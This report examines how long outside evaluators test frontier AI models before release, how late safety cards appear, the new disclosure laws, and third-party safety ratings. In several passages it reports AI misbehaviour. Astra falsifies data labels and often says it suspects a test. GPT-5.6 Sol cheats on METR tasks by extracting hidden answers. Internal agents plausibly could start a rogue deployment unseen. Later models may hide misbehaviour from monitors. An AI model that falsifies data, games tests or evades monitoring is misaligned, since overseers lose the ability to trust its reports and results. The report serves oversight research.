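The figures up to April 2026 in the table below come mainly from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of passages from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. The later figures come mostly from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological dangers.

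| Model and release | Evaluator | Disclosed window | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside red-teamers | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Access to changing versions before launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access until testing ended |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access |
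| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Active testing (most of the work) |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Active testing |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks; 3 weeks | First access to release; active testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | First access to release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Active testing |
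| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Active testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Active testing |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | No figure | Testing unfinished at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Active testing |
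| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days; 18 days | First access to release; first access to final report |

The evaluators in the table do different work, so it is safer to follow one evaluator at a time. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew during the year around the Financial Times report, from six days for o1-preview to seven for GPT-4.5, at least 15 for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5. It then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models also seems to have grown in 2026, although its figure for GPT-6.2 Astra includes days when it may have been waiting for new versions.

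The UK AI Security Institute's time to test Anthropic's models became shorter. It had eight days, including six working days, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had one week for each model.

### What Apollo Research declined to conclude

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or sabotage their work. It received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5, but Apollo indicated that it had less time to test it than those dates suggest.

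Anthropic reported in the model's system card that Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but that the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves at other times. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial new experiments, which would take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment of whether the model was aligned or misaligned.

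To its credit, Anthropic published Apollo's decision, but it still launched the model. The launch evidently did not depend on getting an answer from Apollo, so outside alignment testing did not determine when the model was released.

Much the same happened with GPT-6 Astra seven months later. Apollo had three days to test it, and for two of them it could run tests in large numbers and read the model's reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause.

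Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Because of this awareness and the limited testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour, despite the great apparent improvement, were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time with Astra. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as solving much harder problems without writing out its reasoning. The institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra carries out long tasks. This gap was important because OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

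### The 20-day benchmark

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks and testing methods it covers. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, gives the same figure for assessing "substantially novel systems".

METR first received a version of GPT-5 exactly four weeks before the release, which just met the benchmark of 20 business days, but it actively tested the model for only three weeks. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on the fifteenth business day. The UK institute had three business days with Opus 4.6, or 15 percent of the benchmark. The table does not cover every evaluator. A few have had more than 20 business days with a model, while others have had no access before a release.

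A company that misses the benchmark isn't necessarily careless. Neither document treats 20 days as necessary in every case, and a small update may need less testing than a new kind of model. Longer and deeper access also gives people more chances to tamper with a model or steal it, unless the company protects it well.

The evaluators' statements are better evidence that time was too short. Apollo twice cited limited time as one reason it could not reach a conclusion, and the UK institute reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on Astra.

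### What the figures leave out

Many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. miclchen included only cases with a specific or approximate figure, and the only one from Google is "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Some test lengths are also missing for models released since June 2026, even from companies that usually disclose a lot. METR described in detail which versions of GPT-5.6 Sol it could use, but not for how long. METR also lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, without its length, and Anthropic mentions that METR tested Claude Fable 5.1, but not for how long.

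We can't tell which way these gaps bias the table. The typical testing window is shorter than the table suggests if companies mainly publish windows that look respectable, but longer if figures are published mainly when evaluators want to warn readers that testing was rushed.

Mixing access time with active testing time can distort a trend. METR's active testing time fell by one third between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Comparing the four weeks of access for GPT-5 with the two weeks of active testing for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would make it look as if the time had halved.

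A testing window may also cover a version that the company later changes. The UK institute tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then changed them in response to a problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI's other outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. The institute could not properly test that version, so it could not confirm this itself. Its effective testing window for the safeguards that customers got was therefore zero days, however long it had spent on the earlier ones.

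Evaluators also need different amounts of time. SecureBio can test a new model with question sets it has used before, and it delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. A week could be plenty for that work but far too little for Apollo, which may have to invent scenarios that a model won't recognise as tests.

Finally, almost all of these figures cover testing by outsiders. A company's own staff can test a model throughout its development, so a short period of outside testing doesn't necessarily mean that the company did little testing itself. But it leaves the public more reliant on the company's account of its own tests.

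### Do automated tests make up for lost days?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that testers now get more done in a day. If so, the number of days is a poor measure of the amount of testing, and a shorter testing period need not add risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguard testing for that model as more intensive than for any earlier release. The company used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is equivalent to about 970 A100 chips running for a month, or about 4,200 running for a week, so the figure shows that the effort was large but not how long it took.

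OpenAI reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of GPT-6 Astra's automated jailbreak testing. This doesn't show that the company did less testing, because the count leaves out the other parts and its automated attackers had become more efficient. Fewer GPU-hours, like fewer days, don't prove that testing was weaker.

Automation helps most when people already have a good test and want to run it many more times. Apollo ran Astra on one task 30,000 times within three days and could still say little about the model's alignment. Apollo probably had enough runs but lacked a task that the model would not suspect was a test.

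METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it excluded the runs with cheating. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Running the same tasks for another month would probably not have helped much, because METR needed harder tasks and a better way to handle cheating.

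Some tests also take longer now that models can work for longer. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without human guidance. After 29 hours it broke into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An evaluator with three days could run many such tests at once, but would have little time to study one result before starting another test.

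Automation has therefore probably let testers run more tests in a week. It has helped less with designing new experiments, which Apollo lacked time to do.

### Testing companies between launches

METR has also started to assess companies periodically, whether or not they are about to launch a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered February 16 to March 16. The pilot assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. A second exercise followed between August and October.

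These assessments can go deeper than a test before launch. For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), researchers had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. They concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Testing a model for a few days before its release would reveal little about this risk, because the risk depends on the company's own systems and monitoring.

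METR made a similar argument after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model behaved better, METR would want to know whether it had improved or had only learned to hide its misbehaviour from the monitors. METR does not think a traditional pre-deployment test can settle this.

Assessing companies periodically may be a sensible use of limited staff. A team that spends two months inside a company will have fewer days to test each launch but may learn more. Shorter testing windows could therefore partly reflect a change in method that doesn't reduce safety.

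However, a periodic assessment can arrive too late to affect a release. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) published a review of that part of the report in May, when customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for three months. The original version of the review concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim, although this did not show that the risk was high.

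METR's independence also has limits. It takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR said this review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

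### Time to act on the results

A long testing period is of little use if the results arrive on launch day. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, therefore includes a criterion on how much time staff had to consider the results before release. Companies rarely publish this figure, but we can work out a similar one for a few outside evaluations.

| Model | What the evaluator had done | Release date | Days left before release |
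|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR ended its tests on September 9, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | METR gave preliminary results on August 1, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR gave preliminary findings on November 14, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio gave preliminary findings on October 30, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio gave its final report on November 13, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 4 |

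OpenAI improved GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals in the 18 days before its release. SecureBio tested an early version with the separate biology filters switched off, to see how well the model's own training worked without them. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

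Versions with all the safeguards on had refused throughout, so customers would have had some protection without the fix. But the fix added a second layer in case someone got past the filters. If SecureBio had first received the model three days before the launch, OpenAI would have had to delay the release or fix the problem afterwards.

This also supports testing early checkpoints, which the former OpenAI employee criticised. Testing an early checkpoint gives the company time to fix what testers find, and testing a final one shows what customers will get. SecureBio had both, because it received updated launch candidates on November 6, eleven days before the release. At least for biology, the schedule for GPT-6.2 Astra was better in this respect than the one for GPT-5.5.

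### Do windows shrink most where safeguards improve?

Offsetting should cut testing most for the dangers that new safeguards cover. A simple way to separate it from haste is to compare two dangers at the same company over the same period:

effect of the safeguard on testing = change in days for the danger it covers − change in days for a danger it doesn't cover

Suppose a company introduces a better biology filter. Its biology testing then falls from 15 days to 8, while its testing for sabotage by the model falls from 15 days to 12. Because sabotage testing also fell by three days, three of the seven days lost from biology testing would look like general haste, and the other four might be offsetting. No company has disclosed enough for outsiders to do this calculation with real figures, but there is some suggestive evidence.

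OpenAI's biology safeguards and testing provide some evidence against offsetting. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 10 percent of a set of prompts about severe biological dangers, while GPT-6 Astra refused about 98 percent. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage because attackers had designed the prompts to get past earlier models, but it still suggests a real improvement. Despite that improvement, SecureBio seems to have had more time to test GPT-6.2 Astra in November than GPT-5.5 in April.

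The evidence from cybersecurity also doesn't fit the prediction. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it tested safeguards more intensively than before. For Astra, it had four private red-teaming firms look for jailbreaks, while another firm, Irregular, tested the model's hacking abilities. Companies have to show that a new safeguard works before relying on it, so a better safeguard may at first lead to more testing.

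Safeguards may instead save time on tests of how dangerous the underlying model is. ASL-3 safeguards let Anthropic launch Claude Opus 4 before it had finished assessing the model. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. The model scored above the level that suggests concern on three of four tests of whether it could help novices with known biological threats. OpenAI treated it as High capability as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies might later change this conclusion.

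These are the best examples of companies using safeguards in place of testing. Doing so probably added little risk, since each company protected its model as if it were dangerous. The risk would be greater if a skipped test could have shown that a model needed even stronger protection. OpenAI ran separate tests on Astra for the higher level of biological danger that would require such protection, and the model scored below the thresholds on the four tests OpenAI is keeping.

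Outside evaluators have complained most about time when testing for misbehaviour by the model itself. Apollo had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three days for Astra, and it could not finish its work on Opus 4.6. The UK institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6 for Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour. Misuse filters are not a good reason to shorten these tests, so haste more likely explains the limited time for Opus 4.6.

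It is harder to say whether safeguards explain Astra's short outside test. OpenAI introduced monitoring for misbehaviour with Astra and also judged the model better aligned than its predecessor. Either could have made the company more willing to accept a short test. To find out, we would need to know how long Apollo had to test GPT-5.6 Sol, before OpenAI extended that monitoring to its customers.

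## Do safety reports come out in time for the launch?

Safety reports don't reliably come out in time for the launch. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model to the public weeks before publishing its system card, and OpenAI published no card for another model. California now requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to publish a safety report by launch. A late card is weak evidence of offsetting, because it usually points to haste or slow paperwork, and a company that relies on a new safeguard has a good reason to publish on time.

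### Where the clock starts

The simplest measure is a lag in days:

lag = date of system card − date of first public access

A lag of zero means that both came on the same day, and a negative lag means that the card came first.

Whether a safety report is on time depends on what we count as the launch. Companies often open a model to the public as a "preview" or an "experimental" version and declare it final months later. Suppose a company opens a preview to everyone on March 1, publishes the safety report on March 22 and drops the preview label on May 1. The report is 21 days late if we count from the preview, but 40 days early if we count from the final version. People can use or misuse the model during those 21 days whatever the company calls it, so first public access is the better starting point. We don't count from a restricted release, although a legal deadline can run from one.

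The end date can also be unclear, because companies revise their cards. If a card shows only the date of its last update, the first version may have come out earlier, so we can calculate only the longest possible lag.

### Four cases from 2025

| Model | First public access | System card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | By April 17, 2025 | 23 days at most |
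| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | None to calculate |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | By August 20, 2025 | 42 days at most |

These cases made the news because the cards were late or missing, so they aren't typical. OpenAI, for example, published a card for o3 and o4-mini within a day of launching them that April.

Google promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. On April 2 it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not published one, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The model card that followed was six pages long. Google said a more detailed technical report would come with the final version (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). That report appeared in late June, about three months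 after the public got access to the model. However, Google kept the preview label until June 17, and the six-page card came out two months before that date.

Critics accused Google of breaking several promises. It had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of these pledges set a deadline in days, so it was arguable whether the card was late or not yet due.

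In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers sided with the critics in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, publish safety reports on a set timeline, name its outside testers, and give the exact dates of their work.

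Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5. This answered one of the complaints, since Google had previously refused to confirm the institute's involvement, but it did not explain why the model card came weeks after the model. The lawmakers had the better argument on timing, because Google was offering the preview widely to American college students, which made it effectively public.

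The lag for Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports, also depends on which date counts as the launch. OpenAI first offered the tool only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the system card 23 days later, on the day it extended the tool to cheaper plans. The lag is zero if counted from that second date, but anyone willing to pay for the top plan could have used the tool from the start.

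OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no card for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model that did have a card. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, GPT-4o had stayed below OpenAI's danger thresholds, but outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 did. Any average lag also excludes models with no card, so a company could improve its average by not publishing cards for the models it finds hardest to document.

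VentureBeat reported that Grok 4 became available right after a livestream on July 9. Eight days later, xAI had not published a safety report or answered Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Dan Hendrycks, an xAI safety adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but did not give the results. xAI had not joined the White House pledge, but it had signed the Seoul one.

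xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published after the launch, reports that with its safeguards removed, the version in xAI's consumer app scored 71 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where human experts score about 22 percent. xAI had added narrow filters against help with biological and chemical weapons but did not say when, so outsiders can't tell from the card whether the filters were in place at the July 9 launch.

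### Cards for models released in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners before releasing it to everyone. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published the same day, says OpenAI limited access at the US government's request. OpenAI published a revised card for the general release 13 days later. xAI's Grok 4.20, released in the first months of 2026, also has more than one possible starting date.

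| Model | Starting point | Card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Restricted preview, June 26 | Preview card, June 26 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.6 | General release, July 9 | Preview card, June 26 | −13 days |
| GPT-5.6 | General release, July 9 | Revised card, July 9 | 0 days |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI's own apps, by April 7 | April 7 | 0 days or more |
| Grok 4.20 | Google Cloud, April 14 | April 7 | −7 days |

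OpenAI handled safety reporting far better for GPT-5.6 than for GPT-4.1, and its revision of the GPT-5.6 card was useful. Four private firms started looking for jailbreaks on June 3 and worked for more than a month, so they had not finished when OpenAI published the preview card. In the July card, OpenAI reported that it had dealt with everything those firms found. It added results from a new automated attacker on August 3 and published a separate safety document for updated versions of the model later that month.

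xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the model as already available in the company's web and mobile apps. That wording would fit either a card published on launch day or one published weeks later, so it gives only a minimum lag of zero. The date on Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page makes the same card look a week early, but the page covers only customers who use the model through Google.

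An early card may also contain mistakes. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12 and reports that xAI corrected the results of several tests five days later, including those for hacking and self-harm. xAI deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who relied on the first version had the wrong figures.

These lags cover only OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to its *Announcements* page, but calculating the lag also requires the exact day the card appeared. Without card dates for the main models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, we can't conclude that the industry became more punctual in 2026.

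### What the law now requires

The voluntary pledges let companies decide what counted as a launch. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, settles this for the models it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarised the act's main duties.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a frontier model, and again when it deploys a substantially changed version. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a minimum testing period. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

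AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Calling a release a "preview" therefore makes no difference. The definition also goes further than the British lawmakers' request, because it can cover a restricted release. If GPT-5.6 was large enough to fall under the law, OpenAI's deadline was probably June 26 rather than July 9.

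New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add a nearly identical duty. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same trigger and definition of deployment. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

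A company that signs the European Union's code of practice agrees to give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the European market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if the office believes it is acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead. That extension is about three weeks, roughly the lag of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. But the full report goes to officials, so a late public card doesn't show that a company has missed the European deadline.

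| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | At or before deployment | The public | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same | The public | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | At or before that time, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The EU's AI Office | The underlying duties have applied since August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

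The two state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would fail under this test, because how a model ranks against the developer's other models is irrelevant. But a very capable model can fall outside the laws if its developer trained it efficiently enough to stay under the threshold.

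This gap was large, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that this threshold could miss fairly capable models. Anthropic had supported it as a starting point, and since June had proposed lowering it to 10^25 FLOPs. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes the proposal more credible.

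McCandlish did not say which Claude models fell below the threshold. On *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that several Opus models did but noted that Mythos and Fable could still be above it. SB 53 did not require a card for any Claude model below the threshold, so if Anthropic published one on time, it did so voluntarily.

The threshold also makes it hard to judge whether Grok 4.20's release complied with SB 53. If xAI trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and released it before April 7, the card came too late to satisfy the law by itself. But xAI could have met the requirement with a shorter report published earlier, so the dates on the card don't establish a violation.

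### Late cards and unfinished tests

A late card can mean that a company launched before it had finished testing, or only that it was slow to write up its results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the missing results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that Google had not completed its safety tests. He also considered that Google might have completed them and decided to hold back the results until the full release. Google's account fits this second explanation. The testing dates that the British lawmakers asked for would help settle the question.

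A late card may also describe a different product from the one the company launched. xAI changed Grok 4's instructions soon after its release, when users noticed it was searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The August card covers the version available then, and xAI attributed much of that version's good behaviour in tests to the instructions it was given. The version people used in July may therefore have given harmful answers more often than the low rates reported in the card.

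A system card that comes out on time gives only slightly more reassurance about the testing behind it than a late one. The o3 card was on time, but some testers complained that they had only days to test the model. The UK AI Security Institute was still testing Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic launched it, so no card published that day could have included the institute's final results. The institute also tested GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about, but the institute expected to find more. OpenAI disclosed all of this on launch day, but it released the model with the problem only partly solved.

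xAI's cards also show how little punctuality has to do with safety. Grok 4.20 carried out 30 percent of the malicious tasks in one test, compared with 14 percent for Grok 4. Attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions succeeded 33 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. On the other hand, it lied in 27 percent of cases in a test of honesty, down from 43 percent. xAI may have set up some of these tests differently for the two models, so the changes could be smaller than they look. Either way, the lag would be the same if every one of these figures had improved.

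### Shorter lags after a new law

Suppose that without a law, a company would launch a model on June 1 and publish the card on June 22. A law like SB 53 cuts the lag from 21 days to zero, and the company can comply in several ways without changing its safeguards. It can write the same card faster, which gives the public better information at launch. It can postpone the launch until June 22, which gives people three weeks less exposure to the model. Or it can stop testing early and publish a thinner card on June 1, which may leave the public worse off.

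The law can also make the launch wait for the card. If the card is the last thing to be ready, hiring more writers or using AI to draft it would bring the launch forward. An outsider who sees a release right after a safety report might credit the safety work for the earlier launch, even though the company had only written the report faster.

It is unclear how much SB 53 has reduced the lag. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated November 17, 2025, the day xAI announced the model and about six weeks before the law took effect. xAI may have published on time because it had faced months of criticism over Grok 4, or because California had already passed the law. A better test would compare models just above and just below 10^26 operations, before and after January 2026. If the lag fell equally for both groups, the legal duty probably wasn't the main cause. This test would require companies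 to disclose how much computing power they used for each model, which they rarely do.

To test for offsetting, we would need to look at the reasons a company gives for launching. The European model report may be the most useful source, because the company has to justify accepting the remaining risk and explain how it decided to go ahead. If a new filter had changed that decision, we would expect to find that in the report, but outsiders may see only a summary.

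## Do outside ratings of AI companies show safety being traded for speed?

Outside ratings don't show that AI companies are trading safety for speed, but they could easily miss it. Anthropic's overall grade in the best-known rating barely moved between July 2025 and July 2026, while the company released better models more often. The ratings mostly cover safety practices and disclosure, not how much danger remains after a launch or why a company chose the launch date.

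### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
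| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for identifying and reducing risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions for models, incident reports, positions on new laws |

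The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. They pass it to seven outside reviewers, who include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Another reviewer, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the models of competition described earlier. Reviewers give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, and decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the grades within each domain, and then averages the domains:

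overall score = sum of the six domain scores / 6

A company's overall score can stay steady even after a large cut in testing, because each domain counts for one sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If a company cut its testing so much that its risk assessment score fell by a whole point, from a B to a C, its overall score would fall by only 0.17, and it could make up the loss by publishing more information.

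The reviewers saw evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 six days later, and OpenAI announced its slowdown of Astra in August. The grades therefore don't cover how the companies handled these two models, which provide the best evidence of offsetting.

### The Summer 2026 grades

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33. The table also lists scores from December 2025, July 2025 and the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

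| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
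| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions scored lower in July 2026, and only Meta improved. But the top companies' scores barely changed. The institute seems to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, so OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. If one of the seven reviewers had marked OpenAI one step lower in every domain, its score would have fallen by about 0.04.

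The changes at Meta and xAI are larger, but they may partly reflect who answered the institute's survey. Meta answered after skipping the previous one, while xAI skipped it for the first time. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to reward. xAI's problems went beyond the survey, though, since the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

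The average for the eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Including Mistral, which the institute graded for the first time, lowers the latest average to 1.27. About two fifths of the apparent decline from 1.56 to 1.27 would then come from adding a low-scoring company.

### Comparing the editions

The institute has changed its method with each edition. Its summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2024) lists 42 indicators and seven reviewers. The July edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) had 33 indicators and six reviewers, and the December 2025 edition had 35 indicators and eight reviewers. Only Krueger, Russell, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have served on all four panels.

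The biggest gains came between the 2024 edition and July 2025, when OpenAI's score rose by 0.78 points and Anthropic's by 0.51. The institute also changed its indicators most in that period, so we can't tell how much of the gain was real. The last two editions are easier to compare because the institute kept all 35 indicators from December and added two, on serious incidents and military use. However, two reviewers left between those editions and Trager joined.

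Anthropic's score has stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 since July 2025. This is mild evidence against the simplest story, that a company neglects its safety practices when it speeds up. But the risk may still have grown, because the reviewers grade practices against fixed standards and Anthropic's models became much more capable over the year. The same tests and rules may leave more risk when a company applies them to a more dangerous model.

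### Ratings of transparency

Ratings of transparency fell more sharply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about building their main models, the models themselves, and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

Established companies lost points too, so new companies don't explain the whole decline. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. But the researchers had also changed many of the indicators and how they gathered information. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.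 OpenAI and Meta did submit reports, so this change in reporting can't explain their losses, although the new indicators might.

Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was one of the top scorers.

These scores are still poor evidence that companies are hurrying. Wan and colleagues found that companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and what effects this has. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep these secret, whatever their release schedule. They were more willing to publish tests of capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail to repeat them. Meta released fewer major models than Anthropic in 2025 but lost far more points. We would expect the opposite if speed were the main cause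 of the lost points.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also reports that companies grew less transparent. It uses the same three averages, so it isn't independent evidence of the decline.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

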